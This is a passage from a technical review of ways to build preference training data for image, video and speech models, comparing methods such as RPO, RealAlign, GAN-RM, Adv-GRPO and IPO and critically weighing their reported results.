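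PrefLens still needs one human choice per original image. At five cents per comparison, the price Karthik and colleagues assumed, 7,459 choices would cost about $370. The method builds multiple pairs from each image, but they all reflect the same person's choice.

### Repairing a flawed image

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, instead try to improve a generated image. If the repair succeeds, the generator can learn from the pair how to correct a mistake that a generator really made, whereas few generators produce swirls or JPEG blocks.

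In Rich Preference Optimization (RPO), a vision-language model, LLaVA-Critic, first describes where an image departs from its prompt. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, turns the critique into two or three short instructions, such as "Turn the red dog bright yellow". ControlNet, which steers an image generator with a reference picture, then produces the edited version. It uses the original image as the reference, which keeps most of the picture unchanged, and takes the prompt and the instructions as text.

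Whether the critique helps depends on which model writes it. Compared with writing instructions directly, GPT-4o wrote better ones when given LLaVA-Critic's critique of the image and worse ones when it used its own critique.

RPO's weakness is that the repair often fails. Only about 60% of the edited images scored higher on ImageReward than the originals. Zhao and colleagues therefore use ImageReward scores to pick the winner in every pair, so a failed edit becomes the loser. This means the better image is not known in advance, and RPO is a way of making informative pairs for a reward model to label.

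They produced 100,000 such pairs and used them to further train models already tuned with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Training pairs | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 20.33 |
| 100,000 human | 0.28 | 20.66 |
| 200,000 human | 0.36 | 20.74 |
| 100,000 human + 100,000 RPO | 0.44 | 20.75 |
| 100,000 human pairs, relabelled by ImageReward | 0.39 | 20.45 |
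| The same relabelled pairs + 100,000 RPO | 0.53 | 20.54 |

Adding 100,000 RPO pairs had about the same effect on PickScore as adding another 100,000 human pairs. The bigger gain on ImageReward is hard to interpret, because ImageReward was also used to label the RPO pairs. Relabelling the first 100,000 human pairs with ImageReward, without editing any image, raised the ImageReward score from 0.28 to 0.39.

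Zhao and colleagues did not compare the RPO pairs with 100,000 ordinary pairs of generated images also labelled by ImageReward, which would show whether the edits matter. On SDXL, adding RPO pairs changed the scores very little, and they saw no general improvement in visual quality. They ran no human evaluation.

### Using photographs as winners

If both images in a pair come from a generator, the winner may have flaws too, and training then moves the new generator towards them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, use professional photographs as winners instead. Their method, RealAlign, begins with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and narrows them down without any new human labels:

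1. A colourfulness filter removes flat-looking photographs, which leaves 10,475.
2. A program finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an old inpainting model, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, redraws it. The model is weak, so the redrawn region usually looks worse.
3. PickScore compares each photograph with its damaged copy. The program drops pairs with a negligible difference, which leaves 4,041.
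4. The program keeps the 512 pairs whose photographs have the highest PickScore.

The whole process takes about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card, even if the program redraws all 25,096 photographs.

Training then has two stages, because photographs differ so much from the generator's own output that it learns little from the damaged pairs at first. The first stage sets each photograph against a fresh image from the generator. It uses a training method from *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, with the loss:

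loss = max( −0.001, win gap − lose gap )

The gaps are the same as in Diffusion-DPO, with the photograph as the winner and the generated image as the loser. The loss falls as the model's denoising improves more, relative to the reference model, on the photograph than on its own output. It stops falling once the difference between the two gaps reaches −0.001, so the model isn't trained to separate the pair any further. The second stage applies ordinary Diffusion-DPO to the photographs and their damaged copies.

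Chen and colleagues tested each stage separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DeQA, in the last column, is an automatic measure of technical image quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Damaged pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Photographs against the generator's own images only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |

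The damaged pairs alone produced almost all of the gain in technical quality but very little of the gain in predicted preference. Most of the preference gain came from the first stage, or from the damaged pairs once the first stage had prepared the model for them.

With 512 pairs, RealAlign matched or beat Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its HPSv3 score was 7.33, against 6.80 for Diffusion-DPO. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RealAlign raised the score from 10.03 to 12.77, while Diffusion-DPO reached 10.79. HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, the dataset that supplied the photographs, so it may favour images that resemble them. The lead on PickScore was much smaller, at 22.80 against 22.70, and PickScore was also used to choose the training pairs. The best evidence is a study in which 18 people compared images for 60 prompts and preferred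 RealAlign to both the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the Diffusion-DPO version.

Tests with different numbers of photographs suggest that a small set is enough. Going from 256 to 512 pairs improved most scores, but adding more helped little. Filtering helped but was not essential. Without it, HPSv3 still reached 6.91, though ImageReward was 0.22, compared with 0.38 for the full method.

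### Do the pairs teach taste?

A common objection to constructed pairs is that the generator may learn only to avoid the artificial damage. The generator can learn that swirls are bad from a pair whose worse picture is swirled, but not which of two clean pictures people would prefer. A related worry is that using photographs as the better pictures will teach the generator to imitate photographs even when the user wants a cartoon.

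Bansal and colleagues checked for the first problem by having a language model infer written principles from the pairs in several datasets. The principles from PrefLens covered the same broad topics as those from human choices. The researchers take this as a sign that the pairs capture more than the damage itself, but the PrefLens principles differ in emphasis from those of the human pairs they started with.

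| Topic of the principle | Original human pairs | PrefLens pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding visible defects | 0% | 9% |
| Correct shapes and anatomy | 8% | 17% |
| General visual quality | 4% | 19% |
| Composition | 29% | 19% |
| Lighting and colour | 29% | 22% |
| Match with the prompt and style | 31% | 14% |

These are shares of 49 and 86 principles, not of pairs, so the exact figures mean little. Overall, though, PrefLens pairs give more information about defects and less about composition and the user's request, as expected from the objection.

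Learning to avoid damage may still be useful. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on the human-preferred images alone, both generators performed about as well as their untuned versions, so the damaged losers must have contributed most of PrefLens's gain. This is compatible with RealAlign's finding that damaged pairs alone did little for predicted preference, because RealAlign used 512 pairs with one redrawn region each, while PrefLens used many more pairs and 15 kinds of damage.

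Chen and colleagues answer the objection by varying how they made the losing image. They redrew the damaged region with two stronger models, and in another test replaced the whole image with one that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the photograph's caption. The HPSv3 score stayed between 7.09 and 7.33 in all versions, so the generator is not just memorising the faults of one inpainting model. However, all versions shared the first stage, which had reached 6.83 without any damaged pairs, so the test had little room to show a difference.

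For caption pairs, Cheng Xian and colleagues report that, among the models they compared, those that distinguished more sharply between matching and mismatched captions also scored higher on the automatic preference measures. It is plausible that better matching caused the higher scores, since people care whether an image matches its prompt, but a correlation across a few versions of one generator can't show that it did.

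There is stronger evidence that training on photographs did not spoil other styles, at least with only 512 photographs. In the human study, RealAlign beat the untuned model on 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts. If the two models were equally good, RealAlign would win at least 22 of the 30 less than 1% of the time. Against Diffusion-DPO it won 19 of the 30, and chance alone would produce a result at least as good about one time in ten.

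But photographs may not be the best winners. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with popular AI-generated images as winners, taken from Civitai, a website where users share and react to such pictures. The resulting model beat the one trained on photographs on all six automatic measures, with an HPSv3 score of 8.67 against 7.33 and a PickScore of 21.57 against 21.04. A model trained with winners from Pick-a-Pic v2 also beat the photograph model on five of the six. The measures may favour the look of AI images, since several were trained on people's choices between such images. But if the result holds with human raters, whether people liked the winning images matters more than whether the images are real.

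## Learning from example images with a discriminator

RealAlign needed only 512 winning images, but a program still had to produce a worse image to pair with each one. A discriminator makes that step unnecessary. Once it has learned to tell example images from the generator's output, it can score any new image by how closely it resembles the examples. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fake it till You Make it* that a few hundred good examples can therefore replace hundreds of thousands of human comparisons.

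The approach could also help with labels that go out of date. Developers know where each image came from, so they can retrain a discriminator on fresh output as often as they like without anyone labeling it.

### Generative adversarial networks

The contest between a generator and a discriminator is called a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The discriminator receives an image and returns D, its estimate of the probability that the image is one of the examples and not the generator's work. Its training maximises:

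average of log D(example) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

If D is 0.9 for the examples and 0.2 for the generated images, the sum is −0.33. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image gets −1.39. The generator is then updated so that its images get a higher D, and training alternates between the two networks.

With unlimited data and training, the discriminator would arrive at this answer:

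D(image) = p(examples) / (p(examples) + p(generator))

Here each p is the probability of that image in one of the two sources. A kind of picture three times as common among the examples as in the generator's output gets a D of 0.75, and one equally common in both gets 0.5, whatever its quality. The score therefore measures resemblance to the examples, and it tracks quality only if the examples are better than the generator's current output.

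### Golden answers for language models

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, used this contest to tune language models. To keep the reward model up to date as the language model changed, they went on training it on the language model's latest answers, with this loss:

loss = ranking loss(golden answer, model's answer) + β × ranking loss(human winner, human loser)

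The reward model's loss has two parts, both Bradley-Terry losses. The first trains the reward model to score the golden answers, which serve as the examples, above the language model's current outputs. The second keeps the reward model close to people's actual choices.

In one study, GPT-4 wrote golden answers to the questions from 20,000 human preference pairs. A reward model trained on the human pairs alone predicted people's choices in a test set 63.0% of the time. Adding the golden answers raised this to 66.7%, and two more rounds raised it to 67.6%. Without the human pairs, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above chance. GPT-4's answers are probably easy to tell from a small model's, and learning to tell them apart teaches the reward model little about which of two similar answers people prefer.

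The tuned language models improved less clearly. Their win rates against a common baseline rose by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the tuning method, in a test with only 100 questions. Cheng and colleagues note that a golden answer costs much more to annotate than a comparison, which is why they used GPT-4. Developers of image models have an advantage because they can collect existing good pictures.

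### A generator that competes with its earlier self

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to images without adding a second network. Its method, SPIN-Diffusion, needs one good image per caption. A frozen copy of the generator makes another image for each caption, and training teaches the generator to prefer the good one.

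The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, with the good image as the winner and the opponent's image as the loser. The opponent also serves as the reference model. After each round, the trained generator becomes the next opponent, so the opponent's images get harder to beat. When the team kept training against the original opponent instead, most scores got worse. Yuan and colleagues prove that if the generator matched the example images perfectly, there would be nothing left to learn because winners and losers would look alike.

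The team tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the winning images from Pick-a-Pic as the good examples. The scores below are higher than those in other studies because the team generated five images per prompt and kept the best.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 5.77 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners | 21.45 | 5.95 | 1.11 |
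| Diffusion-DPO on winners and losers | 21.89 | 5.89 | 1.05 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, one round | 21.67 | 6.12 | 1.01 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, three rounds | 22.00 | 6.25 | 1.12 |

After three rounds, SPIN-Diffusion beat Diffusion-DPO on every score without using the losing images. It won 86.8% of comparisons on the aesthetic score and 55.8% to 62.4% on the other scores. But the aesthetic score is the least informative of them. When Yuan and colleagues checked it on 500 prompts sampled from Pick-a-Pic, it agreed with the human choice only 52% of the time, compared with 74% for PickScore. They reported no human ratings of the tuned generator.

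Every example image in the SPIN-Diffusion experiment was one that a person had preferred to another. The paper still describes the method as independent of human preference data, and the algorithm does work with any captioned images. The training curves run past 800,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred are enough.

### GAN-RM: 500 images and a small classifier

Liu and colleagues tested this with their method, GAN-RM, which starts from 500 images in JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney pictures. They call these "preference proxy data" because the images stand in for people's preferences.

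The discriminator is a small classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. The encoder already turns images into lists of numbers, so the classifier only has to learn which numbers are typical of the examples. It trains on the 500 examples, labelled 1, and 500 images from the generator, labelled 0. The prompts for the generated images also come from JourneyDB, so the two groups show similar subjects and the classifier can't separate them by topic alone.

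A thousand images is a small training set, so the method enlarges it with pseudo-labels. The generator makes more images, and the classifier scores and ranks them. The lower-scoring ones get the label 0, and the top ones get a label that depends on their rank r:

y = e^(−αr)

If α is 0.01, the top image gets a label of 0.99, the 50th 0.61 and the 100th 0.37. The classifier then trains again on the enlarged set and learns to treat the generator's most convincing images almost like examples. This could reinforce the classifier's mistakes, since the labels come from its own scores, but in practice the pseudo-labels helped a little. When Liu and colleagues used the classifier to pick the best of ten images, the average ImageReward score was 0.071 with pseudo-labels and 0.048 without.

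The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. Train the classifier to tell the examples from the current generator's output.
2. Generate ten images for each prompt and score them with the classifier.
3. Pair the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Tune the generator on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO.

The experiments used 20,000 pairs and three rounds. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating the images took 24 hours on four graphics cards, and training took two hours. The table compares the result with Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic, which has about a million human labels.

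| Generator | Method | ImageReward | PickScore | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untuned | −0.040 | 19.46 | 72.06 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.180 | 19.87 | 68.15 |
| | GAN-RM picks the best of ten, no tuning | 0.072 | 19.65 | 68.51 |
| | GAN-RM with tuning | 0.240 | 20.03 | 63.61 |
| SDXL | Untuned | 0.790 | 21.24 | 62.83 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 1.033 | 21.63 | 63.24 |
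| | GAN-RM picks the best of ten, no tuning | 0.890 | 21.31 | 62.05 |
| | GAN-RM with tuning | 0.893 | 21.31 | 61.95 |

With 500 unlabelled images, GAN-RM did better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It needed more than one round of training to do so, with ImageReward rising from 0.099 after one round to 0.223 after two and 0.240 after three. On SDXL, its gain in ImageReward was less than half of Diffusion-DPO's, and tuning the generator was hardly better than having the classifier pick from ten images made by the untuned one.

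Even the favourable result doesn't show how much the example images helped, because GAN-RM trained on new images from the generator itself, while Diffusion-DPO trained on old pairs from other generators. A fairer comparison would use PickScore to choose the best and worst of the same ten images for three rounds. If that did as well, the improvement would be due to the fresh pairs rather than the examples.

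The FID scores are even weaker evidence, because Liu and colleagues measured the distance from images in JourneyDB, where the examples also came from. A lower FID therefore shows that the tuned generator's images look more like Midjourney's, which is what the classifier rewarded. In the test of how many examples the method needs, FID after one round of tuning was 66.98 with 50 examples and 66.13 with 500, so 50 were almost enough to teach the Midjourney look. These scores don't show whether 50 were enough to teach what people like.

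Fourteen volunteers compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the untuned version 74.4% of the time. They did not compare the tuned model with the Diffusion-DPO model, so the claim that 500 examples can match a million labels is based only on automatic scores.

For video, GAN-RM used 500 clips from Artgrid, a stock footage library, and three generated videos for each of 5,000 prompts. It raised VideoCrafter2's total VBench score from 80.44 to 81.38, fairly close to the 81.93 that VideoDPO reached with OmniScore, a much more complex judge.

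### What the classifier cannot see

GAN-RM's classifier takes only the image as input, not the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a cat scores just as well if the user asked for a dog. This did no visible harm in the experiments on image quality. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose slightly from 0.698 to 0.710 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

It may have mattered more when Liu and colleagues used the method to make generators safer. The examples were 15,690 safe images, over 30 times as many as in the quality experiment, and the classifier learned to tell them from images the generator made for unsafe prompts. An automatic measure of inappropriate content fell from 42 to 18 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51 to 17 on SDXL. But CLIPScore also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591 and from 0.673 to 0.613 respectively, and FID got worse on both models.

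Some loss of text match is desirable, because a safe image can't fully match a prompt for an unsafe one. But a generator can also score well with this classifier by drawing something harmless and unrelated to the prompt. Two remedies are to also give the classifier the prompt, or to add a separate score for text match. Picking the safest of ten images was a milder option, with inappropriate content at 34 and CLIPScore at 0.659 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

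### Adv-GRPO: retraining the reward during reinforcement learning

GAN-RM updates its classifier only between rounds, so the generator trains on fixed pairs within each round. Adv-GRPO, from *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), updates its classifier while the generator trains. It tunes Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO, using groups of 16 images per prompt. The example images, called references, come from another generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each training prompt.

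One version starts from PickScore. Mao and colleagues noticed that PickScore often gives good reference images low scores and favours oversaturated colours, which a generator can learn to exploit. Adv-GRPO therefore tracks two averages during training, the score of the generated images and the score of the references. If the generated images score higher, the program takes this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder. The loss is the GAN's, with the references as the examples:

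loss = −average of log R(reference) − average of log(1 − R(generated image))

The reward R ranges from 0 to 1. Retraining lowers the reward for whatever the generator has been exaggerating, and GRPO continues with the corrected reward. Some of PickScore's bias remained, and the team reports that the generated images kept outscoring the references throughout training.

A reward that follows fixed rules, such as the accuracy of text in the image as read by a program (OCR), can't be retrained as a discriminator. For OCR, Mao and colleagues use example images without a discriminator. Their reward is a weighted average of text accuracy and CLIP similarity to a reference image.

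The most ambitious version drops PickScore and learns the reward from the references. It uses DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without captions or human labels. DINOv2 stays frozen and turns an image into one list of numbers for the whole picture and another for each small patch. A small trainable head scores the whole picture and a random selection of patches, and the reward combines the two:

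reward = 0.7 × global score + 0.3 × average patch score

Suppose a picture is well composed but has smeared textures, so its global score is 0.6 and its average patch score is −0.2. Its reward is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.36. A second picture with the same global score but clean textures, and an average patch score of 0.4, gets a reward of 0.54, so GRPO trains the generator towards the second picture.

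The head is trained with a hinge loss, which pushes scores apart only until references score above 1 and generated images below −1. It gets ten updates for each generator update. In an ordinary GAN, such a well-trained discriminator can be a problem because it scores every generated image as clearly fake, which provides little information about how to improve the generator. GRPO is less sensitive to this because it scores each image relative to its group, so 16 images that all score about −3 still get clearly different advantages. However, this also magnifies meaningless differences between the scores.

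### What people thought of the results

The adversarial reward in Adv-GRPO barely lowered the automatic scores relative to Flow-GRPO. With PickScore as the reward, Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, compared with 22.82 for Flow-GRPO and 21.70 for the untuned model. With OCR as the reward, both methods raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. The human comparisons showed a much larger difference.

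| Adv-GRPO's reward | Compared with | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 70.0% for image quality |
| OCR and similarity to references | Flow-GRPO with OCR | 85.3% for aesthetics |
| PickScore, retrained | Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.6% for aesthetics |
| DINOv2 | Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.4% for aesthetics |
| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO with similarity to references, measured by DINOv2 | 66.3% for quality, 75.2% for aesthetics |
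| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 93.5% for image quality |

The second-to-last row is the most useful comparison for judging the discriminator. Both models learned from reference images through DINOv2, but Flow-GRPO used a fixed similarity measure while Adv-GRPO kept retraining its discriminator head. People preferred Adv-GRPO's images.

The precision of these win rates is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix give different numbers of judgements. The main text reports 12,000 over ten comparisons, which would be 1,200 for each and a margin of error of about 3 points on a 70% win rate. The appendix describes 100 questions with three annotators each, or 300 judgements. If those cover all ten comparisons, each has only 30 and the margin is about 16 points. The 93.5% win rate would be convincing even with 30 judgements, but the 66.3% win rate would not.

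The DINOv2 reward also improved how well images matched their prompts, although its head doesn't take the prompt as input. GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69, after training on prompts of the same kind. This is probably because many failures to follow a prompt are visible in the image alone. Garbled letters and merged objects look unlike anything in the references, so the head can penalise them without the prompt. It would have no such basis for penalising a wrong number of well-drawn objects, such as three apples instead of four.

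### Who chose the examples?

None of these methods requires anyone to compare two outputs during training, but most of the example images reflect earlier human judgements. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected the *JourneyDB* pictures from a public Midjourney channel, where users enter a prompt and select the image they prefer for enlargement. Picking one image out of four amounts to three comparisons, so GAN-RM's 500 examples may contain up to 1,500 human preferences. Midjourney's developers can also learn from such choices.

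Adv-GRPO's reference images, which come from Qwen-Image, probably also reflect many human labels that Mao and colleagues did not have to collect. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images for each prompt, and the developers used these choices to tune the model with DPO.

This undermines the claim that example images make preference labels unnecessary, but examples could still require much less human time. A developer without access to such collections could hire someone to choose the images. If that person looked at 20 candidates for every image kept and spent five seconds on each, choosing 500 images would take about 14 hours. Judging the 851,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 once, at six seconds each, would take about 1,400 hours. The saving depends on whether a model can learn as much from the 500 images as from the labelled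 pairs.

Example images also let fewer people decide what the generator learns to produce. A set of 500 images chosen by one curator reflects that person's taste, whereas Pick-a-Pic draws on the preferences of thousands of users. Liu and colleagues warn that poor examples would weaken the reward model and that biased ones could steer the generator towards harmful output. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 readily adopted those styles. This is useful for a developer who wants a particular look, but the discriminator can't distinguish the features people value from those the examples happen to share, so it will reward dark backgrounds if all 500 images have them.

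Researchers could test how much users' choices matter by running GAN-RM once with images that Midjourney users selected and once with images that the same users passed over. If both sets worked equally well, the benefit would come from the general quality of Midjourney's images, and the users' choices would add little.

### Learning from a better generator

Midjourney and Qwen-Image are stronger than the models that learned from their images. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, can improve the weaker model with or without a discriminator. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives GenEval scores of 0.87 for Qwen-Image (0.91 after reinforcement learning) and 0.62 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Adv-GRPO's improvement from 0.61 to 0.69 closes about a third of the gap to Qwen-Image's 0.87.

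Mao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference images, the simplest form of distillation. People preferred the DINOv2 version of their method in more than 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and quality. The adversarial reward is therefore a better way to learn from the references than copying them directly. It also needs few references. Similarity to them, as measured by DINOv2, rose from 0.592 before tuning to 0.621 with either 200 references or the full set. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would remain if the references came from a generator no better than Stable Diffusion 3.

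The same doubt applies to a successor, *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses a discriminator as the reward while training a fast generator to imitate a slow one. The discriminator can score noisy, half-finished images, so every denoising step gets its own reward instead of sharing the finished image's. The fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 needs four steps instead of 40 and scores 84.65 on DPG-Bench, higher than the original. It must have learned something from a source other than the original model, and one likely source is the training images, which came from the Adv-GRPO project.

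If the gains come mainly from better examples, they should shrink as the generator's images approach the examples in quality. GAN-RM's results fit this pattern, since it raised ImageReward by 0.28 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by only 0.10 on the stronger SDXL. Diffusion-DPO gained 0.24 on SDXL, slightly more than its 0.22 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so SDXL still had room to improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but there is a good reason to expect one. Once the generator's images are as good as the examples, a discriminator can only teach it to copy the remaining differences, while a person can still judge which of two excellent images is better.

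The developer of a leading generator therefore gains the least from an approach like TPO's, which uses DALL·E 3 images. Such a developer could use photographs instead, as RealAlign does, or have people pick out the generator's own best images. The second option brings back human labelling, with people choosing from many outputs instead of two.

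## Having people referee between two models

Developers who still rely on human choices can try to get more training data from each one. Imbalanced preference optimization (IPO), which Zhou and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, turns a few hundred judgements into several thousand labelled outputs. Two models answer the same input, a person picks the better answer, and a program gives the same label to similar answers that nobody has checked.

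Two of the paper's three tasks, speech translation and sound captioning, turn audio into text. Only speech synthesis produces media, and that experiment used the fewest labels, so most of the evidence for IPO comes from models that generate text.

The abbreviation is also confusing, because "IPO" more often stands for identity preference optimization, an unrelated variant of DPO for language models.

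### Why the method needs two models

A speech translator usually generates its output with beam search. At each step, it extends several partial sentences by one word or word fragment and keeps the n most probable results. This produces n complete candidates, called the beam, of which the user normally sees only the top one. The candidates often differ by just a word or two, so a listener has little reason to prefer one over another. Two different models are more likely to produce translations that a listener can tell apart.

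Arena's users also vote between two models, but their votes train a separate reward model. In IPO, both models train on the results and can then compete again. Zhou and colleagues call this contest model adversarial sampling.

### From one judgement to ten labels

One round works as follows:

1. Models A and B each produce a beam of five candidates for the same recording.
2. A person listens to the recording, compares one answer from each model and picks the winner.
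3. The program adds the winning answer to its model's wins and the losing answer to its model's losses. This creates four sets: A's wins, A's losses, B's wins and B's losses. If both answers are good, both count as wins, and if both are bad, both count as losses.
4. The program copies each label to the other four candidates in the same beam.
5. The program balances each model's wins and losses with outputs from the other model.
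6. Both models train on their balanced sets.

Each judgement therefore labels ten outputs, so 400 judgements produce 4,000 labelled outputs. People compared only 800 of these. The other 3,200 have pseudo-labels.

The balancing step matters when one model is much stronger. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which A wins only 2 of 10 rounds. Leaving out the copied labels, the training sets look like this:

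| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own wins | 2 | 8 |
| Own losses | 8 | 2 |
| Borrowed outputs | 6 of B's wins | 6 of A's losses |
| Total | 8 positive, 8 negative | 8 positive, 8 negative |

Without borrowing, A would have four times as many negative examples as positive ones, so it would learn mostly what to avoid and very little about what to produce. The six borrowed answers show A what a better model wrote for recordings on which A lost. The paper acknowledges that this is a form of distillation. The method needs only the text of B's answers, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

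### The loss

IPO adapts its loss from KTO, the method that trains on single outputs labelled good or bad. The implied reward is the same as in DPO, except that IPO divides it by the length of the output:

reward = (β / length) × log(tuned probability / reference probability)

The reward then goes into a value function that depends on the label:

value = σ(reward − z) for a win

value = σ(z − reward) for a loss

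loss = average of (1 − value)

Here z is KTO's reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model, recalculated for each batch. At the start of training, the reward and z are both zero, so every output has a loss of 0.5. The loss falls as the rewards for winning outputs rise above z and the rewards for losing outputs drop below it.

Dividing by length stops long outputs from getting a larger reward just because they have more words. If tuning makes every word 1.2 times as probable, the logarithm of the probability ratio is 1.8 for a 10-word caption and 5.5 for a 30-word one. After division, both captions get the same reward, 0.18 × β.

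Zhou and colleagues set β to 0.1 for outputs that a listener judged and to 0.05 for copied or borrowed ones. Early in training, halving β roughly halves an output's effect on the model. But each judged output has four copies, which together have about twice its effect, so most of the damage from a listener's mistake comes from the copies.

The method doesn't use pairs because neither model has any of its own. Copying the labels gives all five of A's candidates for a recording the same label, so A never has both a winner and a loser for the same input. The KTO-style loss avoids this by comparing each output with z instead of with another output. DPO would also work if the program paired A's answers with B's. Zhou and colleagues mention this option but report no results for it.

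### Speech translation with 100 to 400 labels

The translation experiments used two models, Whisper-large-v2 and SeamlessM4T-large-v2, and recordings from the FLEURS benchmark. One native speaker each of German, French and Chinese listened to the recordings and chose between the two models' English translations. If a judgement takes 30 seconds, 400 of them take about three hours and 20 minutes.

BLEU scores measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The columns show how the scores changed with the number of human judgements per language.

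| Language and model | None | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400, without copied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Whisper | 34.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 35.9 |
| German, SeamlessM4T | 37.1 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| French, Whisper | 32.2 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| French, SeamlessM4T | 33.7 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 34.4 |
| Chinese, Whisper | 18.4 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Chinese, SeamlessM4T | 23.0 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 25.9 |

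These are large gains for so few labels. SeamlessM4T improved by 3.7 points on average with 400 judgements, and about nine-tenths of that gain came from the first 200. In a test with 100 recordings per language, people also preferred the tuned models to the originals in all three languages.

Copying labels helped SeamlessM4T a lot, as its average gain was only 1.8 points without copying. Whisper's average gain fell from 2.7 to 2.1 points without copying, though in French it did slightly better. But copying also gives the models five times as many training examples, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether repeating each judged output five times would have worked just as well.

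Whisper's results look a lot like distillation from SeamlessM4T. With 400 judgements, Whisper finished 0.1 to 0.2 points below SeamlessM4T's starting score in all three languages, as if it had stopped improving once it nearly matched its teacher.

SeamlessM4T's gain is harder to explain, because Whisper was weaker in every language. SeamlessM4T may have learned from the recordings where people preferred Whisper's translation, or from seeing which of its own translations they rejected. Any training on FLEURS recordings could also have produced some of the gain. An ordinary fine-tuning run on a few hundred reference translations would have helped separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

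### GPT-4 as the referee

For a larger experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the listeners with GPT-4, which gave 400 judgements per round in 15 languages. The table shows average BLEU scores.

| Training | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| One round, with a separate model for each language | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Repeated rounds | 27.5 | 33.2 |
| One round, with a single model for all languages | 26.0 | 31.0 |

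Whisper gained most where it had been weakest, rising from 9.2 to 17.5 in Tamil, but after one round it was still below SeamlessM4T's starting score in all 15 languages. The team repeated the process three times and found that further rounds brought no improvement. Repetition also stopped helping SpeechAlign, which tunes speech generators to prefer real speech to synthetic speech. Its results with DPO improved up to the third round and got worse in the fourth, according to *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

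Human judgements worked slightly better than GPT-4's. In German, French and Chinese, both models scored 0.4 to 0.6 BLEU points higher with 400 human judgements than with 400 from GPT-4, even though GPT-4 saw the reference translation for each recording. This gave GPT-4 an advantage, because BLEU rewards similarity to those references. The experiment therefore measures how well the models learned to match references more than how well they learned what people like.

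The SeamlessM4T result that Zhou and colleagues describe as a new state of the art is one only among models that translate speech in a single step. *GenTranslate* (2024) reports results on the same 15 test sets. There, the untuned SeamlessM4T averaged 32.3 when it transcribed each recording and then translated the transcript, almost the same as one round of IPO. Adding a language model that merges the five candidates in the beam raised the average to 34.2, above IPO's best score of 33.2, though training that language model required reference translations.

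### Captioning sounds

Two listeners made 400 choices between captions from Pengi and Qwen-Audio, two models that describe recordings. The scores below are CIDEr scores, which measure overlap with captions written by people and give rare words more weight.

| Human judgements | Pengi | Qwen-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.416 | 0.441 |
| 100 | 0.435 | 0.460 |
| 200 | 0.444 | 0.469 |
| 400 | 0.448 | 0.473 |
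| 400, without copied labels | 0.440 | 0.447 |

Copying labels again mattered more for the stronger model, Qwen-Audio. It kept less than a fifth of its gain without copied labels, while Pengi kept three-quarters. This may be because the weaker model can learn from the stronger model's better answers, while the stronger model depends more on labels for its own.

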